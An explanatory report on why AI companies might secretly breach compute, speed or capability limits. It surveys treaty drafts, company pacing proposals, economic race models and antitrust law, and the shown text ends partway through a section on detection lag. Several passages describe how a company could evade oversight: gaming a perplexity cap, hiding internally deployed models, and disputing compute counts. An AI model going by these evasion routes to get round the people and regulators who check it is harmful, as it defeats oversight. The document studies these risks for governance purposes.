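# Competitive and financial pressures on AI companies to breach compute or capability limits

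## What the limits are and how a company could breach them

Limits on AI development would stop companies from training AI models above a certain size, or from building models above a certain level of ability, until safety work has caught up. Governments have agreed on similar ceilings for missiles and nuclear tests, but private companies do nearly all of the leading work in AI, and a company could break a limit that its own government had signed and wanted to keep. A company's violation is an *unsanctioned breach* if its government's leadership neither ordered nor approved it.

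### Training, compute and the companies

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them by running data through specialised chips. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. The second stage, post-training, now consists largely of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. For years companies got most of their gains by making pretraining bigger. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they then turned to putting pretrained models through large amounts of RL, a change that complicates every kind of limit.

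Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 2.4 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators because chips are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips easier to control than data or algorithms. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), as long as pretraining drove progress, regulators could also see who was scaling up by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

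Frontier AI companies train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees want a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that staff at those four companies had asked the US government to help plan one.

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and its most consequential form is using models for AI research. The people who want limits worry most about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Such a loop could run entirely on internally deployed models.

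### Limits on compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favours a halt to the most advanced AI work, has drafted a treaty that would limit the compute used to train AI. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

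These limits are low. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the cap. The draft also bars anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at half their peak speed they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

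A FLOP ceiling is probably the hardest kind of limit to dispute when a company trains a model from scratch in a single run, but companies rarely work that way. They train a base model, fine-tune it several times and use it to generate data for its successor, so somebody has to decide which of that computation counts as one run. Reinforcement learning makes the count harder because the model spends much of the process generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like serving customers at the chip level. Yet Scher and colleagues want chip monitoring to start by distinguishing training from ordinary use.

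Better algorithms also produce more capable models from the same compute. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that contributes to frontier development, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. In principle, this stops companies from using better algorithms to get around a compute limit, but deciding whether someone has breached the research ban takes judgment. For example, it may be unclear whether an engineer who makes a data centre run more efficiently is doing forbidden research.

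Assessments differ on whether compliance could be checked today. Scher and colleagues believe the scheme in their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Harack and colleagues, a group that includes Scher, judge that rules on data-centre computations can't yet be verified but could be after about five years of serious effort. Much of the difference probably comes from their assumptions. The draft treaty gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, while Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on secrecy and that companies will be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

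### Limits on speed

A government could also limit how fast models improve instead of how large they are. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the growth of frontier capability at a certain rate per year. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up.

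*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, lists five principles for legislation. One is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, a step also supported in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Another is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

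The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), scathingly compared the fortnight to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic's recent pace lends his criticism some force. ABC News, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), had reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

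Most of the terms in the promise need definitions before anyone could enforce it. Training has no clear end, because a company can keep post-training a model that its staff already use. Whether a model "advances the frontier" depends on the test used and on what rivals have not disclosed. Safety and capability experiments can use the same code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three quantities a regulator might track instead: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee what AI agents do, and how the company divides its compute. All three come from internal records, so an outsider must either trust the company or have someone inside it.

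### Limits on capability, and the dispute over perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting capability itself in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen over time, and said a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI had not specified where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considered the proposal a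 fancy way of having no limits.

The two have in mind a measure called perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At each position in a passage of N fragments, a pretrained model assigns some probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over all N positions, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

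OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure the week before and published the company's own figures, which showed a marked acceleration over the past year. He conceded that publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed that (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity has one clear advantage over a count of FLOP because it captures progress from better pretraining algorithms as well as from more chips.

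Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but found faults in it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for RL, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes from Kaplan's post that companies would have an incentive to get more out of RL and could use the intervening time to find better ways of training. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures and described the faults as things a complete regime would have to mitigate, so Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, overstates the point by taking it to mean that the limit would not work at all.

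The evidence supports Kaplan on the importance of RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with RL accounting for much of the gain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect across open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a composite index of benchmarks rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75). If that carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says it may not carry over, and a real cap would give companies a strong incentive to put more effort into post-training.

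A company could also game perplexity by worsening a model's score without making the model any less capable. The most detailed account of this comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model assigns Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would catch that at once. It is harder to judge cases where a company has an honest reason for the change, such as training for something other than predicting the next fragment, cutting text into fragments differently, or adding data that happens to worsen the score. Faisal also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are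 comparable. A shared test set would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily. They support the cap on balance, but warn that unused algorithmic advances would accumulate while it was in force, and that a company that then broke it could catch up very quickly.

### What counts as a breach

Four acts can be called a breach. The most obvious is training a model with more compute than a cap allows. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so it can hardly exceed the cap by accident, though it may dispute the count.

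With a capability limit, unlike a compute limit, a company may learn only afterwards that it has crossed it. Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but it is harder to predict what capabilities reinforcement learning (RL) will add. A company could therefore cross the limit in good faith, then commit the real violation by continuing without reporting it after finding out.

A company could breach a limit by deploying a model without approval, even if the model itself is legal. Unlike a public release, internal deployment isn't visible to everyone, and a rule that covers only release doesn't restrict it.

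Finally, a company can reinterpret the rule or get it changed. It might decide that two runs are separate or that its new model does not quite advance the frontier, or it might persuade the regulator to raise the threshold. If the rule is the company's own policy, the company can rewrite it. Whether any of this is a breach depends on who has the final say over the rule's text, so it may well tempt a company that would never knowingly break the law.

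### Where the government stands

A government may have ordered a breach on its territory, knowingly tolerated it, been unaware of it, or opposed it. If the government ordered it, the breach is state policy and the company is a contractor. The breach is clearly unsanctioned if the government did not know about it or opposed it. Toleration is a borderline case, because officials' silence may reflect oversight, indecision or tacit approval, and a company may read it as permission. Rival governments would often struggle to tell the four cases apart, because evidence of a run above the cap does not reveal who approved it.

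Under international law, a state's responsibility for a company's breach generally depends on the state's role in it. The 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, treat a private company's conduct as the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it (Article 8), had given the company governmental powers that it was exercising (Article 5), or afterwards acknowledged and adopted the conduct as its own (Article 11). The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that American funding and training of the Contra rebels was not enough to make the rebels' abuses American acts. A state can still be responsible for its own omissions, because the duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states that it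 knows of or ought to foresee. So a state is responsible for a breach it ordered, and very likely for its own failure to act on one it tolerated. Not knowing about a breach excuses a state only if its monitoring was reasonable, and a government that opposed the breach and did what it reasonably could would normally not be responsible. Treaties can impose stricter rules, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does by making states responsible for what their private companies do in space, whether or not the states were careless.

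### The pressures, and the lack of a precedent

Four pressures could push a company to breach a limit. It may fear that a competitor will train a stronger model first and take its customers. It needs to show investors steady progress to justify the money it has already raised and to raise more. It can lose researchers to whichever company offers the best models and the most compute. Finally, its managers may believe that their government wants the country to be ahead badly enough to excuse or protect them.

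No government has a binding cap in force on training compute or capability, so nobody has yet observed how these pressures act on one. The thresholds now in law trigger duties instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents or face fines, but may go on training. California's SB 53 likewise uses a compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, to determine which developers must publish safety policies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reported in June 2026 that the US government was still searching for a federal approach, and in December Parekh was looking to the incoming Congress for rules in 2027. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

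The closest thing to a capability limit now in operation is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Such promises concern the relevant companies and technology, but breaking one is not necessarily illegal. Firms in other industries have broken binding rules on arms, exports and safety when they had less to gain. Economic models and laboratory experiments can isolate a single pressure, but they leave out most of what a real board would weigh. Any estimate of the likelihood of an unsanctioned breach has to combine these kinds of evidence.

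## Economic models of why companies race

A company can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still benefit most from building it faster, because it shares the danger with its competitors but keeps most of the advantage of being early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had. Economists have built several models of the AI version. Most of these models don't include a law, so they can't show that a company would break one, but they indicate roughly how strong the temptation would be and what it depends on.

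### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

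Suppose that n teams race without knowing how capable any team is, including their own. Each chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The importance of capability relative to cutting safety is μ, and e is how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

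In this model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's and their own capabilities. For two teams and the same parameter values, the risk is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. The risk is highest in the last case because two teams who can see that they are nearly level will cut precautions to get ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

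The finding about knowledge matters for capability limits because companies can see who is ahead from any shared measure of capability. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced the finding to the assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees a win. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but only if rivals are in fact far apart, because they compete less when they learn this.

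### The price of another month

The teams in that model choose how careful to be, but limits on AI development are mostly about how fast to go. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the choice of speed directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company has a growing stock of compute and chooses a constant share of it to use for capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, which would wipe out every company's stake, whichever company caused it.

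Hazard is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of this rate over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent.

Slowing down has two opposing effects on H. It gives safety researchers longer to learn, and in Gan's baseline a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. But it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down. The rest of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that extra time makes AI safer.

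The value of a month, V, is the amount H falls when every company slows down enough to finish one month later. If V is 1 per cent, the extra month lowers H by 0.01.

If one of N companies that are level with one another finished a month earlier, it would get its money sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, or 3 per cent a year.

It would also improve its odds in the contest for commercial leadership. If no catastrophe happens, each of the N companies has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB). Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. In the baseline, there are three companies, κ is 0.075, and the prize is worth 3B, which makes π one half. A month's lead then raises a company's chance of winning from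 33.3 to 35 per cent, which adds 0.05B to an expected stake of 2B, a gain of 2.5 per cent. In general, the gain is κ(N−1)π/N.

The cost is extra hazard. One company's model accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so if that company alone finishes a month earlier, H rises by V/N. The company has no reason to change its pace when the cost equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

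V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month saves more hazard than that.

With three companies, the hurdle is 8.25 per cent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3 per cent. Discounting contributes 0.25 per cent and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5 per cent. The other 0.50 per cent, or (N−1)r, comes from the part of the shared risk that a company ignores because it falls on the other two.

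A common rule, one limit that binds every competing company at once, removes most of this pressure to race. The companies all finish together, so someone wins the prize at any pace and hurrying improves no one's odds. As a group, they also bear all the hazard they add. Discounting is the only remaining reason to hurry, and they would jointly accept another month of delay whenever it saved more than 0.25 per cent, a threshold that is 33 times as high when they race.

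The table gives Gan's results for the baseline and some variations.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
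| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when companies race, compared with 69 months and 6 per cent under the common rule. But that rule nearly halts capability research by leaving it 0.06 per cent of compute. The cut has to be this large because research responds weakly to compute, and compute doubles every six months. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. Governments seem more likely to accept a delay of at most a year, and the best common rule within that limit still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

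### Why a company would leave the agreed pace

Suppose the three companies have promised one another to keep to the common pace. At that pace, a month changes the hazard by 0.25 per cent. A company that finishes a month earlier adds a third of this, about 0.08 per cent, but gains 33 times as much, 2.75 per cent, from earlier money and better odds. The other two have the same incentive, and if all three act on it, they return to 18 months and 75 per cent, which is worse for all of them.

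The company in this example has a reason to break the pledge even if it is fully convinced of the danger and trusts its rivals, because a head start improves its odds whether or not the others keep their word. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Turning the pledge into law changes this incentive only if the company also expects to be caught and penalized.

A company that slows down alone doesn't reduce the risk much. If one of the three companies drops to the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Gentler restraint is about as ineffective, since a company that cuts its research share to 10 per cent achieves 30 per cent of the benefit of a common rule at the same level.

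In the model, when one company holds back, its rivals take the lead, as critics of unilateral restraint usually warn, but they also slow down, because they have less to gain from hurrying when one contender is far behind. This result depends on the size of the prize. The baseline is exactly at the boundary where a small step back by one company leaves the others' pace unchanged, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

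Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also works poorly. When companies in the model devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety research instead of 5, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe is 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on pace, the chance is 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, which lets each company set its own pace.

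The race speeds up as more companies join, because each one counts a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The common rule's hurdle stays at 0.25 per cent regardless of their number, so the gap widens with each entrant. Gan assumes here that adding companies does not make the industry as a whole more dangerous at a given pace. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

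Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow companies to the coordinated pace, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all of the hazard its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

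The largest term in the hurdle has the least evidence behind it. The model assumes that racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research, and at that pace a month is worth 8.3 per cent of hazard. Gan did not measure κ, but chose it so that the contest accounts for whatever discounting and uncounted risk leave unexplained. This shows how much the contest would have to matter if the rest of the model were right. It is not evidence that the contest does matter that much, because managers who thought AI less dangerous would race just as fast for a smaller prize.

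The assumed research share is at least plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That spending may not all have been for capability research.

The 75 per cent figure is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that analysed the perplexity cap. Gan treats it as the top of a range. When Gan recalculates with 25 per cent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, still about seven times the common rule's hurdle. At that figure, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

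The contest also explains less of the difference. In the 75 per cent case, making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to the common rule. In the 25 per cent case, it goes 69 per cent of the way. Both figures overstate the contest's share because they depend on removing it before the uncounted risk. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain three times the weight, so the two effects multiply, and whichever is removed first accounts for more of the reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case.

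If the danger is lower, companies would move fast even without a prize to win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe, although a full-speed takeoff ought to be riskier than what the respondents had in mind. If the chance at full speed is 10 per cent, a month's delay at the assumed pace saves only 0.63 per cent of hazard. Because companies discount the future and leave some of the risk uncounted, a month's delay would have to save 0.75 per cent to be worthwhile to them, so they would go at least as fast as the assumed pace. That is still faster than they would go under a common rule. For companies with these beliefs, measures that only make the prize smaller would do little to slow them.

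Gan's model omits several things that could change its results. The companies earn nothing from customers along the way. They also choose one pace at the start and can't respond when a rival pulls ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms do respond to each other, and a high enough risk can rule out perpetual racing. Finally, Gan's companies lose only their own stakes in a catastrophe. Executives who care about the rest of humanity, or about their own lives, would want to go slower than the companies in the model.

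### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous. It assumes that the industry shares a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety, whereas Gan gives each company its own compute. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

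They also find that a firm can expect to profit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want regulation, because common constraints would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This might explain why some executives call for limits while investing billions in what those limits would restrict. It also suggests that a company's support for a limit is weak evidence that it would comply, since a firm that wants a limit because it would otherwise race might well start racing again if it came to believe that others were cheating.

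They find that giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI more dangerous on arrival, because the firms have less to spare for safety. This complicates the case for limits on compute. They are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single company. If it can convincingly commit to going slower, they expect competitors to slow down in response, possibly to everyone's benefit.

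Competition can also make companies release AI too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first. Releasing early wins market share, which can lead both firms to release too soon. But if their systems are similar, each firm can learn from what happens to the other's, and when testing is unreliable, both may wait for the other to release first. Waiting makes sense in this model because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period. In Gan's model, by contrast, the first catastrophe ends the game for everyone, so no firm can learn from a rival's mistake.

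Choi and colleagues also describe races that happen only because each firm expects the others to release early. If real companies are in that situation, reliable assurance that the others are waiting might stop them without any penalty. In Gan's model, assurance alone wouldn't stop a company, because a head start is worth having whether or not the others wait. The models can't settle which account is closer to the truth, but the answer matters a good deal for how severely a limit would have to be enforced.

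### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a common rule among themselves, even if it would leave them all better off. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These normally include agreements to restrict output, which a pact to delay new AI models closely resembles.

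The companies' antitrust risk depends on how they arrange the pause. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) compared four versions of a scheme under which companies stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A contract among the companies risks being held illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still oblige the others to stop, which may make the arrangement equivalent to a contract among them. If the law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

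So the legally safest form of voluntary restraint is unilateral, which achieves only about a quarter of the benefit in Gan's model. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pact more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed. Safety is not a reliable defence either. When an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and action by state attorneys general. And since courts don't generally enforce unlawful agreements,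 a company that left such a pact would probably have little to fear from its former partners.

In September 2026, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down AI development. The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on a single day, when Amodei published the first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement by AI company staff, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and wrote in the essay that it would help if the US government mediated,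 or at least enabled, talks between companies about slowing down.

The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that established companies want protection from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable. Gan finds that a race among fewer companies is safer, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and that conclusion favors the companies already in the race.

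There are narrower options. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model can't show that an exemption would be harmless. Felstead, in an earlier article for Lawfare, proposed a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, and new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Lawyers and economists have not settled whether any of this is necessary, and contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating it in November.

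Felstead prefers a statute that requires companies to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A statute would deal with the antitrust problem but would not by itself reduce what a company could gain by secretly going faster than the others.

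## Models of secret cheating and slow detection

A company that secretly goes faster than it promised keeps its advantage only until its rivals notice and speed up too. Fear of that reaction might be enough to make it keep its promise. This can't be tested in Gan's racing model, because the companies in it can't respond to one another's moves. They can in a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, where two companies that care only about profit can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without a law or regulator, provided that racing is dangerous enough and cheating is detected soon enough.

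### Two companies and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each company chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, regardless of what the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both companies face the same hazard λ, which may increase with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

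Until then, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βA′)

Here α is how strongly a company's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at the rate r. A disaster costs them only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

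The companies can both race forever, or they can pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed g without crossing it. Pacing lets profits grow at g(α−β) with no risk. Racing lets them grow at α−β, but a disaster may end them at any time. With a constant hazard, and starting level at the threshold, each unit of current profit is worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α−β))

racing: 1/(r − (α−β) + λ)

If the hazard rises with distance, an "effective hazard" replaces λ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

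Theorem 1 of the paper divides the possibilities into three regions according to this hazard. It concerns equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither company would gain by changing its strategy alone. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the boundaries between the regions are 0.5 and 1.

If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Racing adds (1−g)(α−β) to profit growth, which is more than the hazard takes away, so a company does better by racing regardless of what its rival does.

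Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each company prefers to pace if its rival does, but to race if its rival always races. In the illustration, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a company with a small lead slows to the threshold, waits for its rival to catch up and then resumes racing. It gains a short safe interval but loses its lead, and earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing throughout.

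Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a company with a lead benefits from temporarily slowing to the threshold, because the risk it avoids outweighs losing some of its lead.

The middle region is (1−g)β wide, so it exists only because each company's progress hurts the other's profits. Faster safety progress favours pacing because it leaves less extra growth for a racing company to gain. A higher hazard also favours pacing. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, patience favours pacing too, because patient companies give more weight to the dangers that come late in a race.

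Executives have described a situation much like the middle region. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall that Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Even companies that follow the pacing strategy will race if capability is already so far above the threshold that waiting for safety to catch up isn't worthwhile. By the paper's formula, two evenly matched companies in the numerical case would wait at most about 0.07 time units at a constant hazard of 0.7, and 0.12 at a hazard of 0.9. An agreement reached late may therefore fail even between companies that would have kept an earlier one.

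### When a rival sees new capability late

In the analysis so far, each company sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies have internal models that outsiders don't know about. Proposition 4 of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that each advance stays hidden for a time L, until the company deploys it and its rival can see it. L is then the detection lag, the time between the start of a breach and its discovery.

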